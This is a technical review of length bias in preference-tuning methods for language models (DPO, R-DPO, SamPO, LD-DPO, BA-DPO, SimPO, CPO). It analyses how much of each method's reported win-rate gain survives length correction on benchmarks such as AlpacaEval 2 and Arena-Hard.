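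Park and colleagues examined the implicit reward and found that it had little or no correlation with length on answers from the dataset, but that length explained 30 to 46% of its variance on answers the tuned models had written. They take this as a sign that DPO extrapolates, so that a link between reward and length too slight to notice within the data becomes strong on answers longer than any the model trained on. Some of the correlation may be arithmetic, however. The implicit reward depends on a sum of log-ratios over tokens, and a tuned model picks tokens that, on average, it rates as more likely than the reference model does. The sum therefore tends to grow with each token, whether or not training favoured length.

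Their remedy, R-DPO, starts from the same trade-off between reward and drift as DPO but subtracts a small amount $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. The derivation then runs as before, with $r - \alpha|y|$ in place of $r$. The best model gives each answer a probability of

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y) - \alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big).$$

Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\, d(y) + \alpha|y|$ plus a quantity that is the same for both answers to a prompt and so cancels. The loss becomes

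$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\, d(y_w) - \beta\, d(y_l) + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\big].$$

The new term penalizes length, despite the plus sign in front of $\alpha$, because the whole expression inside $\sigma$ has to account for the annotators' choice. When they chose the longer answer, the length term already accounts for part of that choice, so the model has less to learn from the pair.

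With $\alpha = 0.01$, $\beta = 0.1$ and two answers that differ by 100 tokens, the length term is 1 or −1. If the preferred answer is longer, the loss assigns it a 73% chance of winning before training begins. If it is shorter, that chance starts at 27%, and the log-ratios must differ by 20 for it to reach 73%. At the first training step, a pair whose preferred answer is shorter therefore has 2.7 times the weight of a pair whose preferred answer is longer, whereas plain DPO would weight them equally. Park and colleagues describe the term as a separate learning rate for each pair.

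With the penalty, the models' answers were still somewhat longer than the starting model's, but they no longer went far beyond the lengths in the data. To measure quality, Park and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with the preferred answers from the dataset, in random order. At the same $\beta$, the penalised models' win rates were slightly higher than the unpenalised models' on the dialogues and slightly lower on the summaries, and neither difference was statistically significant. Since GPT-4 tends to favour length, the shorter answers should have won less often. Either the extra text had won few comparisons, or the penalised models made up for its absence with better answers.

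The more telling comparison is between models whose answers have the same average length. Park and colleagues trained models with a small $\beta$ and a length penalty, and their answers were as long on average as those of plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalized models' win rates were close to 20% higher on the dialogues and close to 15% higher on the summaries. Since average length was equal, the judge's preference for longer answers can't explain the difference. Part of it surely comes from the smaller $\beta$, since plain DPO at 0.5 stays close to its starting point and learns less. But without the penalty, the extra learning had come only with much longer answers, so the penalty made it possible to separate quality from length.

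Park and colleagues also tracked one pair of runs over two passes through the dialogue data. Plain DPO nearly doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of the first pass. Its win rate peaked there, and after that only length and drift increased. The run with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the drift. This suggests that plain DPO learns length first, because it is an easy feature, and then fails to improve further.

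These results come from one small model, two datasets and one judge, and later results have been less favourable to the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tested it again on the summaries in their scaling-law experiments, using Pythia 2.8B. With or without the penalty, win rates rose and then fell as the models drifted further from their starting point, so verbosity isn't the only problem when DPO training goes too far. Where training allowed only a little drift, the penalised model did worse than plain DPO. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in a model with 1 billion parameters than in larger ones.

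The effect of a length penalty also depends on the starting model. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, published in May 2026, reports raw Arena-Hard scores with token counts. Starting from an instruct model, R-DPO, which penalizes length, scored 55.0 with answers of 524 tokens, and DPO scored 54.0 with 533, so the penalty didn't lower the score. Starting from an SFT model, R-DPO scored 28.7 with 731 tokens, and DPO scored 38.5 with 921. The penalty may have removed useful content there, or the judge may have rewarded DPO's extra text; we can't tell which from the scores alone. DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. The SFT model itself had scored 9.9 with answers of 1,254 tokens, and DPO nearly quadrupled that score while making the answers more than a quarter shorter.

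### Counting the tokens differently

R-DPO keeps the sum over all tokens and adds a term to offset length. SamPO, a method from Lu and colleagues, instead changes the sum by randomly sampling only as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one has. In the example with 200 and 100 tokens, both answers would then have a log-ratio of 2, which removes the spurious margin. A per-token average would also remove it, but Lu and colleagues found that averaging smoothed out differences between tokens, and the version they tried scored lower.

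On AlpacaEval 2, the Tulu2-13B starting model averaged 262 tokens per answer, with a raw win rate of 5.1% and an LC win rate of 10.0%. DPO raised the length to 372 tokens, the raw win rate to 10.7% and the LC win rate to 15.0%. SamPO scored higher than DPO on both measures, at 11.8% and 17.6%, with shorter answers of 339 tokens. R-DPO is the most informative run for claim (a), that tuning improves a model over its starting point, because its answers, at 250 tokens, were slightly shorter than the starting model's. Its raw win rate still rose 2.4 points to 7.5%, a little over two fifths of DPO's raw gain.

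By contrast, DPO hardly changed the length or score for Llama3-8B-Instruct, presumably because Meta had already trained that model on preferences. SamPO shortened the model's answers from 421 to 375 tokens and raised the raw win rate from 22.6% to 29.0%. Lu and colleagues also had 30 annotators mark a 72-billion-parameter model's answers as acceptable or incorrect. The acceptable share averaged 70.0% before preference training, 72.0% after DPO and 78.2% after SamPO.

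LD-DPO, from Liu and colleagues, reduces the influence of the part of the longer answer that extends past the length of the shorter one. It multiplies the log-probability of each token in that part by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 (unrelated to R-DPO's $\alpha$) and counts all earlier tokens in full. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the influence of the excess text entirely. Liu and colleagues tested the method on three model families, using a "base" version of each that they fine-tuned themselves and an instruct or chat version released by its developer. The table gives LC win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

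| Model | Before tuning | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, base | 6.6 (220) | 6.7 (266) | 7.6 (198) | 8.8 (259) | 10.4 (208) |
| Llama2-13B, chat | 23.5 (452) | 25.5 (487) | 26.3 (461) | 26.1 (484) | 28.2 (449) |
| Llama3-8B, base | 8.4 (167) | 12.6 (235) | 12.2 (155) | 14.6 (200) | 16.8 (144) |
| Llama3-8B, instruct | 38.3 (326) | 40.2 (393) | 41.1 (318) | 40.8 (368) | 44.0 (308) |
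| Qwen2-7B, base | 7.6 (173) | 10.2 (204) | 8.8 (168) | 10.9 (187) | 12.1 (155) |
| Qwen2-7B, instruct | 34.1 (373) | 35.6 (437) | 38.9 (365) | 37.1 (399) | 40.9 (356) |

Liu and colleagues report that LD-DPO shortened answers by 7.8 to 37.9% relative to DPO. LD-DPO's answers were also shorter than the starting model's in all six rows, and its LC win rate was 4 to 8 points higher. These win rates are length-corrected, and the regression used to correct them might favour short answers. But results were similar for Llama3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length. The starting model scored 24.3 with 470 tokens, DPO 27.6 with 560 and LD-DPO 28.0 with 485, so DPO's small gain didn't depend on its 90 extra tokens.

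The ranking of the methods is less trustworthy because Liu and colleagues tuned their own method, LD-DPO, more than R-DPO. They tried ten values of $\alpha$ for LD-DPO and report the best one for each model, but used a single penalty strength for R-DPO. This favours LD-DPO on claim (b), whether one tuning method beats another.

In their search over $\alpha$, scores peaked at 0.3 for the Llama2 chat model, 0.5 for Llama3-8B-Instruct and 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Setting $\alpha$ to 0, which ignores the excess text altogether, did worse for all three, so some of what annotators liked about the longer answers was content. The best value was lowest for the Llama2 model, the weakest of the three, which fits the finding that small Pythia models rely more on length, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

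Other methods correct for length in the reward model or make a simpler change to the loss. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) removes the influence of length from the reward model that labels the pairs, then runs ordinary DPO. In its tests, this beat R-DPO on win rate and length control. *Limite 1B* (November 2026), a technical report on a small open model, replaces the summed log-ratio with its per-token average and raises $\beta$ to 5 to compensate. For a 50-token answer, this gives each token the same weight as ordinary DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. SimPO also divides by length.

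### Several rounds of training

Length grows fastest when developers repeat DPO, each time on new answers from the latest model. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* did this for three rounds with openchat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, using a reward model to pick the preferred answers. Without a length penalty, the answers reached about 5,600 characters. With R-DPO's penalty from the second round on, they stayed at about 2,000. The penalized model had a lower raw win rate (50.3% versus 57.6%) but a higher LC win rate (50.5% versus 45.5%).

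The restrained model beat the verbose one on Arena-Hard, 20.7 to 18.1, even though that benchmark doesn't correct for length. However, a single round of ordinary DPO scored 22.1, so the two later rounds brought no benefit on harder prompts.

The scores after each round are more useful than the final comparison:

| Stage | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
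| Starting model | 1,376 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 2,058 | 30.5 | 29.4 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 1,938 | 41.7 | 42.1 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 2,045 | 50.3 | 50.5 |

The first round made the answers about 50% longer, which may explain some of its gain. Between the first round and the third, the raw win rate rose by another 20 points while the average length stayed the same, so verbosity didn't cause this rise. It could still reflect other preferences that the reward model and the judge share, since the reward model was trained on rankings by GPT-4 and the judge was a version of GPT-4. Meanwhile, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 72.0% to 65.8%.

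### When the restraint overshoots

Every method so far requires someone to choose how strongly to restrain length. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, September 2026) estimates that strength during training. Its loss has an extra term like R-DPO's, but the term depends on whether an answer is long, not on its exact token count, and its coefficient is fitted along with the model. The preferences came from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 identified annotators made about 31,000 choices. Ferrara and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three times with each method.

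An answer counts as long if it has at least one and a half times as many words as the other answer in its pair. The main measure, the held-out gap, is how much better the implicit reward predicts annotators' choices on pairs with one long answer than on other pairs. The gap is positive if the model has learned to favour long answers and negative if it has learned to favour short ones. A separate reward model served as the judge.

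| Method | Tokens (0.5B) | Gap (0.5B) | Judge (0.5B) | Tokens (8B) | Gap (8B) | Judge (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 289 | – | −1.34 | 310 | – | 4.85 |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | −0.66 | 378 | 0.095 | 6.52 |
| BA-DPO, one shared coefficient | 341 | 0.019 | −0.66 | 344 | 0.034 | 6.10 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | −0.74 | 317 | −0.038 | 5.73 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | −0.76 | 383 | 0.061 | 6.70 |

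R-DPO removed most of the added length but overshot, making its gap negative at both sizes. SamPO failed in the opposite direction, with answers clearly longer than DPO's at 0.5B and about as long at 8B. This contradicts Lu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, who both found SamPO's answers shorter than DPO's. The method is evidently sensitive to the data. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), which uses synthetic preference pairs to update a model's knowledge, SamPO's outputs shrank to two words.

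At 8B, the judge's scores rise almost exactly in step with answer length, from the starting model through R-DPO, BA-DPO and DPO to SamPO. It is therefore unclear from them whether BA-DPO's answers are slightly worse than DPO's or merely shorter, so they can't be used to assess claim (b). They are still informative about claim (a), because R-DPO's answers were only eight tokens longer than the starting model's, yet the judge scored them 0.88 higher, about half of DPO's gain. At 0.5B, R-DPO kept nearly nine tenths of DPO's gain with less than a quarter of the added length, although the scores varied a good deal between runs.

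A stronger penalty was harmful. With $\alpha = 0.02$, a value taken from earlier work, the 0.5B model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens, but another surface feature, Markdown formatting, increased. The share of answers with Markdown, adjusted for length, was 70%, compared with 62% under DPO.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe this as a general risk in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a reward model, with and without a per-token penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither happened without the penalty. The experiment didn't use DPO, but the warning also applies to DPO. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods for removing such biases and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out a substitution.

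### What retraining shows that a regression cannot

If a model's longer answers win more often, the LC regression can't separate the judge's preference for length from its preference for the added content. Retraining produces shorter answers that a judge can score directly, with no adjustment. The best evidence for claim (a) comes from such raw scores: the 20-point rise at constant length in the later rounds of iterative training, and R-DPO's higher raw win rate on Tulu2 with answers shorter than before. These results show that preference optimisation can improve judged answers without making them longer. The share of DPO's raw gain that survives ranges from about two fifths on Tulu2 to all of it for Llama3-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard.

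Retraining can't settle how much length a model ought to lose, because preference data alone cannot separate a bias towards long answers that every annotator shares from a real benefit of longer answers. Ferrara and colleagues prove that raising the shared bias in the equations and lowering the true value of length by the same amount doesn't change the predicted choices. In both BA-DPO and R-DPO, a person decides how long a good answer should be, either by keeping the model near its starting habits (BA-DPO) or by picking a penalty (R-DPO).

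## How much of the gains reported for DPO and SimPO is left after correction?

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) changes the reward so that it no longer adds up over tokens, which avoids a length penalty whose strength someone must choose. The paper also reports raw and LC win rates, with answer lengths, for nine tuning methods and the models they started from, so we can calculate how much of each gain the correction removes. DPO and SimPO keep at least three fifths of their raw gain in every setting, and in some settings the corrected gain is larger than the raw one. SimPO still leads DPO after correction, but only by four to six points, and the lead depends partly on tuning.

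### SimPO's loss

DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become since training began. SimPO ignores the starting point and scores an answer by its average log-probability per token under the model in training:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

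This formula has no $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so training needs no reference model. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less run time and 10% less peak memory than with a standard DPO implementation. $\beta$ now mainly scales the difference between the two averages. The new parameter $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's.

Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for one of their models. Consider these values for a pair in which the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and both have an average log-probability of −1. Each answer then has a reward of −2, whatever its length. The rewards cancel, leaving only the margin, and the preferred answer's chance of winning under the loss is 27%. To raise that to 73%, training has to make the preferred answer's average log-probability 1 higher than the rejected answer's,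 which makes a typical token of the preferred answer about 2.7 times as probable as one of the rejected answer. Extra tokens raise the reward only if they are more predictable to the model than the rest. Dividing by length also evens out the training steps, because a 200-token answer no longer contributes twice as much to the gradient as a 100-token one.

Meng and colleagues had a second reason for the change. DPO's implicit reward compares the model's probabilities with those of a reference model, but only the model's own probabilities matter when it writes an answer. DPO's reward can therefore rank a pair correctly while the model still assigns the rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token. This happened in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly.

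Without a reference model, nothing in the loss explicitly holds the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues rely on small learning rates and varied training data to keep it there. They measured only modest drift but concede that a model could in principle reach a low loss while its answers degenerate.

### What dividing by length contributes

If SimPO didn't divide by length, the two answers in the example would start with rewards of −400 and −200. The preferred answer would be far behind only because it is longer, and training would have to make long answers more probable to close the gap. DPO is less affected because its reference model assigns similarly low log-probabilities to long answers, and the log-ratio subtracts them.

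Meng and colleagues removed each of SimPO's two components in turn and added length normalisation (dividing by the number of tokens) to DPO. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. One is a base model fine-tuned on example answers, and the other is a finished instruct model.

| Loss | Mistral-Base, raw | Mistral-Base, LC | Mistral-Instruct, raw | Mistral-Instruct, LC |
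|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 20.8 | 21.5 | 34.8 | 32.1 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 13.2 | 11.9 | 19.7 | 19.1 |
| SimPO without the margin | 14.3 | 16.8 | 34.2 | 30.9 |
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.1 | 24.9 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalisation | 17.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 | 21.7 |

On Mistral-Base, removing SimPO's length normalisation cut the length-controlled win rate from 21.5% to 11.9%. The raw win rate also fell, even though the average answer grew from 1,868 to 2,345 characters. Meng and colleagues found long, repetitive passages in the output, and the judge's bias toward longer answers evidently doesn't extend to those.

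Without length normalisation, the LC win rate of Mistral-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 13 points, although its answers became slightly shorter (2,067 characters instead of 2,193). Length normalisation must therefore do more than keep answers short. It also changes what the model learns from pairs whose answers differ in length. Without it, when the preferred answer was the shorter one, it received a lower reward than the rejected answer.

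Meng and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation between a model's average log-probability for an answer and the answer's length, using answers kept out of training. It was 0.82 for SimPO without length normalisation, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO, which is similar to the starting model's. DPO therefore leaves a model with a stronger bias towards long text than SimPO does when it scores given answers, but this doesn't predict how much the model writes. Meng and colleagues note that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or shorter.

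The last row of the table suggests that the benefit of length normalisation depends on the data. With it, DPO nearly caught up with SimPO on Mistral-Base but got worse on Mistral-Instruct. Meng and colleagues explain that preferred answers tend to be longer in the Mistral-Base training data, whereas preferred and rejected answers are of comparable length in the Mistral-Instruct data. Length normalisation may therefore account for most of SimPO's advantage over DPO on Mistral-Base, but the advantage on Mistral-Instruct must come from something else.

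### Gains over the starting model

The main comparison covers four models. Mistral-Base and Llama-3-Base had only had supervised fine-tuning before they were trained on UltraFeedback. For Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3-Instruct, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt from the model itself and picked the best and worst with PairRM, the reward model Snorkel had used. In July 2024 they repeated the Llama-3-Instruct runs with labels from a stronger reward model, ArmoRM. That September they also used ArmoRM for Google's instruct model Gemma-2-9B. The raw win rates and lengths for Gemma come from *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card* by Meng, Xia and Chen.

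The gains below are percentage-point differences from the starting model. Contrastive preference optimisation (CPO) is included for the two models on which its raw and corrected results differ most.

| Starting model | Method | Average length in characters | Raw win rate | LC win rate | Raw gain | LC gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | None | 914 | 6.2 | 8.4 | – | – |
| | DPO | 1,477 | 12.5 | 15.1 | +6.3 | +6.7 |
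| | SimPO | 1,868 | 20.8 | 21.5 | +14.6 | +13.1 |
| Mistral-Instruct | None | 1,676 | 14.7 | 17.1 | – | – |
| | DPO | 1,808 | 24.9 | 26.8 | +10.2 | +9.7 |
| | SimPO | 2,193 | 34.8 | 32.1 | +20.1 | +15.0 |
| | CPO | 3,245 | 28.8 | 23.8 | +14.1 | +6.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | None | 1,082 | 4.6 | 6.2 | – | – |
| | DPO | 1,585 | 15.5 | 18.2 | +10.9 | +12.0 |
| | SimPO | 1,795 | 20.3 | 22.0 | +15.7 | +15.8 |
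| Llama-3-Instruct | None | 1,920 | 25.3 | 26.0 | – | – |
| | DPO | 1,883 | 37.9 | 40.3 | +12.6 | +14.3 |
| | SimPO | 1,825 | 40.5 | 44.7 | +15.2 | +18.7 |
| | CPO | 2,166 | 32.2 | 28.9 | +6.9 | +2.9 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | DPO | 2,000 | 47.5 | 48.2 | +22.2 | +22.2 |
| | SimPO | 1,777 | 47.5 | 53.7 | +22.2 | +27.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | None | 1,571 | 38.1 | 51.1 | – | – |
| | DPO | 2,016 | 65.4 | 67.8 | +27.3 | +16.7 |
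| | SimPO | 1,833 | 65.9 | 72.4 | +27.8 | +21.3 |

Length correction reduces the gains most for models whose answers became much longer. SimPO keeps three quarters of its raw gain on Mistral-Instruct, where it lengthened answers by 31%, and about the same share on Gemma. DPO keeps 61% of its gain on Gemma, where it lengthened answers by 28%, and CPO keeps less than half of its gain on both models. On Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels, DPO and SimPO both shortened answers, and their gains increase after correction.

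Mistral-Base's answers doubled in length after SimPO training, but nine tenths of the gain remains after length correction. The starting model's answers were very short, at 914 characters, and its win rate was so low that there was little for the correction to adjust.

Gains in raw and LC win rate aren't strictly comparable point for point, and this matters for the smaller changes. A starting model's raw and LC scores differ, and a point means more near 0% than near 50%. For instance, DPO's gain on Llama-3-Base grows from 10.9 to 12.0 points under correction, but it shrinks when measured in odds, because DPO multiplied the model's raw odds of winning by 3.8 and its corrected odds by 3.4. The same happens to DPO's gain on Mistral-Base. The growth on Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels holds up on either measure. The correction also adds some noise, because the regression of Dubois and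 colleagues has a separate length coefficient for every model, and each LC gain is the difference between two models' estimates.

Llama-3-Instruct provides the best evidence for claim (a), that tuning improves a model over its starting point, because the evidence doesn't depend on the length correction. SimPO raised the raw win rate by 15.2 points while making answers 95 characters shorter. On Arena-Hard, which doesn't correct for length, the starting model scored 22.3 with answers of 596 tokens, DPO 32.6 with 528 and SimPO 33.8 with 504. The confidence intervals of both tuned models are well above the starting model's. A judge's preference for long answers can't explain these gains, since the answers became shorter.

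The Arena-Hard gains on the other models are harder to separate from answer length. On Gemma, DPO raised the score from 40.8 to 58.9 and SimPO to 59.1, but answers grew from 545 tokens to about 700. On Mistral-Instruct, DPO raised the score only from 12.6 to 16.3, with slightly longer answers.

Snorkel's model is a useful comparison for Meng and colleagues' DPO model because both started from the same Mistral-Instruct model and learned from PairRM's preferences. Snorkel repeated DPO over several rounds, whereas Meng and colleagues generated their data in a single pass, sampling answers at the temperature Snorkel had used. Without best-of-16 selection, Snorkel's answers were about 50% longer than those of the single-pass model. Its raw win rate was five points higher, but its length-corrected win rate was no higher.

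### CPO's lead over DPO reverses

On Mistral-Instruct, CPO's raw win rate is 3.9 points higher than DPO's, but its length-controlled win rate is 3.0 points lower. CPO's answers averaged 3,245 characters, 79% more than DPO's. This is unsurprising given CPO's loss function, which uses no reference model and sums the log-probability of each answer, much like SimPO without length normalisation. CPO also adds a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred answer, and Meng and colleagues think this term keeps it from doing as badly as SimPO does without normalisation.

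On Llama-3-Instruct, CPO trails DPO by 5.7 points before length correction and 11.4 after. On Llama-3-Base, *SimPO* gives different scores in its main and detailed results for CPO and two other methods, so a comparison there would be unreliable.

Arena-Hard has no length penalty, and Meng and colleagues suggest that it may favour longer answers for this reason. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO has the highest score of all the methods, 22.6 against 21.0 for SimPO and 16.3 for DPO, but it uses 812 tokens per answer, against 539 for SimPO and 518 for DPO.

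Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, evaluated the same methods on the same models and also reported Arena-Hard scores with length control and with style control. CPO's apparent advantage over DPO again disappeared after correction. On Mistral-Instruct, CPO led DPO by 1.2 points without correction but trailed it by 2.5 with length controlled and by 3.5 with style controlled. On AlpacaEval 2, its raw lead of 7.8 points became a deficit of 0.3, which is effectively a tie. CPO also wrote the longest answers of the twelve methods in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, from both of that paper's starting models, so its long answers are not an accident of one training run.

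This is the clearest case in which raw scores lead to the wrong conclusion on claim (b), whether one tuning method beats another. Choosing between CPO and DPO by raw win rate on Mistral-Instruct would have meant picking the method whose main effect was to make the model's answers longer.

### SimPO's lead over DPO

Length correction doesn't reverse SimPO's lead over DPO in any of the six settings. The table gives the lead in points, with the difference in average length on AlpacaEval 2.

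| Setting | SimPO's extra length in characters | Raw lead | LC lead | Arena-Hard lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | +391 | 8.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | +385 | 9.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | +210 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | −58 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | −223 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −183 | 0.5 | 4.6 | 0.2 |

Length correction shrinks SimPO's lead over DPO where SimPO's outputs are longer and enlarges it where they are shorter. The raw leads range from zero to 9.9 points, while the length-controlled leads all fall between 3.8 and 6.4. Much of the variation in the raw leads thus appears to come from length, and SimPO's underlying advantage seems fairly steady.

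The judge's scores support that steady advantage more directly in the first three rows of the table than in the last two. In the first three, the judge preferred SimPO's answers by a wide margin, and the regression discounts part of that margin for length. In the last two, the judge scored the methods about level, and nearly all of the LC lead comes from the regression's estimate of how SimPO would have done with longer answers. The scores in those rows directly support only a more modest claim, that SimPO got about the same score with answers roughly a tenth shorter. That is an improvement for readers who value brevity, but it isn't the same as better content.

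The Arena-Hard results are inconclusive. SimPO clearly leads DPO in the first three settings, where the confidence intervals don't overlap, but its answers there were also 4 to 25% longer. In the other three, its answers were shorter and it leads by about a point or less. On Llama-3-Instruct with the original labels, the intervals overlap, at 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO and 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO. Either the judge marked SimPO down for brevity, or the methods differ little once the starting model is strong. Meng and colleagues lean towards the second explanation for the ArmoRM runs, writing that better models and better data make the differences between algorithms less pronounced.

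An example from the paper shows what the extra length on Mistral-Base can consist of. The prompt asks how to tell whether someone is interested in a conversation or only being polite. The DPO model listed six numbered points, while the SimPO model sorted its advice under three headings, with two or three longer points beneath each. Meng and colleagues reasonably consider the SimPO answer easier to read, but much of the advice (eye contact, follow-up questions, body language) is the same in both. Length control would discount some of the credit the judge gave for the added text, but not any credit for the headings.

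#### Are the leads larger than the noise?

For AlpacaEval 2, Meng and colleagues list a standard deviation of the win rate for each model in the four main settings. It is 1.2 points for SimPO and 1.0 for DPO on Mistral-Base, 1.4 and 1.3 on Mistral-Instruct, 1.2 and 1.1 on Llama-3-Base, and 1.4 for both on Llama-3-Instruct. These figures are evidently what the *AlpacaEval* documentation calls the standard error, the uncertainty in an average over 805 prompts, since the spread of scores on single prompts would be far larger.

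Every lead in these four settings exceeds the standard deviation of either model. A stricter test compares each lead with the error of the difference, which is 1.6 to 2.0 points if the two scores are treated as independent. All four LC leads are more than twice this error, though barely so for Llama-3-Base and Llama-3-Instruct. Among the raw leads, the 2.6-point lead on Llama-3-Instruct is less than twice the error. The test is approximate because the paper reports errors for the raw win rate but not for the LC win rate. The gains of DPO and SimPO over the starting models are all at least four times the error of the difference, so this kind of noise does not threaten claim (a).

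However, the standard error reflects only the choice of prompts. It doesn't include variation from retraining the model or changing its settings, and SimPO can be sensitive to those. In the SimPO repository, Meng and colleagues describe the learning rate as the most critical setting. With the ArmoRM labels on Llama-3-Instruct, three learning rates gave LC win rates of 38.8%, 44.6% and 53.7%. Only the highest beats DPO's 48.2%, and that model also lost a good deal of accuracy in maths. But on Gemma, three learning rates all gave LC win rates between 71.0% and 72.4%.

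The search ranges in the paper also allow more combinations of settings for SimPO than for DPO. DPO has 12 (three values of $\beta$ and four learning rates), while SimPO has 48 because of its extra parameter $\gamma$. The ArmoRM run on Llama-3-Instruct went outside the original range, using $\beta = 10$ at the suggestion of researchers at Meta. Picking the best of more attempts tends to produce a higher score even when the methods are equally good.

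R-DPO is a fairer comparison on this point, since its length penalty also brings its search to 48 combinations. SimPO still leads it on LC win rate by 4.1 points on Mistral-Base, 4.8 on Mistral-Instruct, 4.4 on Llama-3-Base and 3.6 on Llama-3-Instruct, so the extra search is unlikely to explain the whole lead. SimPO's scores also seem repeatable, since *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports LC win rates for SimPO within a point of the originals on Llama-3-Instruct and Gemma.

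The choice of preference labels mattered more than the choice of loss. On Llama-3-Instruct, using ArmoRM instead of PairRM to label the data raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.9 points for DPO and 9.0 points for SimPO. DPO with ArmoRM labels reached 48.2%, compared with 44.7% for SimPO with PairRM labels.

### Does an LC score above the raw score rule out length exploitation?

SimPO doubled the length of answers on Mistral-Base and added two thirds on Llama-3-Base. Meng and colleagues nevertheless state that SimPO doesn't significantly lengthen answers compared with the starting model or with DPO. This is correct on Llama-3-Instruct, but the table of top models they refer to includes SimPO entries only for Llama-3-Instruct and Gemma.

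The appendix to the SimPO paper acknowledges that SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 can be up to 26% longer than DPO's, and presents a comparison of LC and raw win rates as a stronger indicator of whether SimPO exploits length. According to the appendix, SimPO's LC win rate is consistently higher than its raw win rate, "demonstrating minimal exploitation of response length". But the LC win rate is lower in one of the four main settings, Mistral-Instruct, where it is 32.1% compared with a raw win rate of 34.8%.

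The larger problem is that the correction is relative to the GPT-4 Turbo baseline, whose answers average 2,049 characters. A model that writes less than that will usually gain from the correction, whether or not training has made it wordier. The detailed results in *SimPO* show this pattern. They have 40 rows, one for the starting model and one for each method in each of the four settings. In all 31 rows with answers under 1,950 characters, the LC win rate is higher than the raw win rate. In the other nine, it is equal or lower. The 31 rows include the four starting models, which had no preference training from Meng and colleagues.

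An LC score below the raw score also does not show that a method's gain comes from length. *MaPPO* (2025), which introduces another DPO variant, reports an extreme example based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The comparison model had a raw win rate of 57.0% but an LC win rate of only 33.8%, with answers of about 3,200 tokens. MaPPO raised the raw win rate by 5.1 points and the LC win rate by 5.3, with slightly shorter answers. Both models were plainly too wordy by the standard of the correction, but MaPPO's improvement over the comparison model did not come from length.

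A better indicator of length exploitation is how the gap between the LC and raw win rates changes during training. On Gemma, the starting model's LC win rate was 13.0 points above its raw win rate. The gap fell to 6.5 points after SimPO training and to 2.4 after DPO. This narrowing means that part of the raw gain came with longer answers, so length correction reduces the gain from 27.8 points to 21.3 for SimPO and from 27.3 to 16.7 for DPO. By the appendix's argument, both methods would still count as minimal exploitation, because their LC win rates remain above their raw ones. The case for minimal exploitation is good on Llama-3-Instruct, where the gap widened from 0.7 points to 4.2 under SimPO.

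The gap between the two gains is best read as the part of the improvement that depends on accepting longer answers. It doesn't prove exploitation, because the added text may be useful.

### The comparison with proprietary models

Meng and colleagues also compare their best models with proprietary ones from the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, which bears on claim (c), that open models match them. The DPO version of Llama-3-Instruct leads Claude 3 Opus by 8.8 points in raw win rate but trails it by 0.2 after length correction, because Claude's answers averaged only 1,388 characters. The SimPO version's lead over Claude falls from 11.4 points to 4.2.

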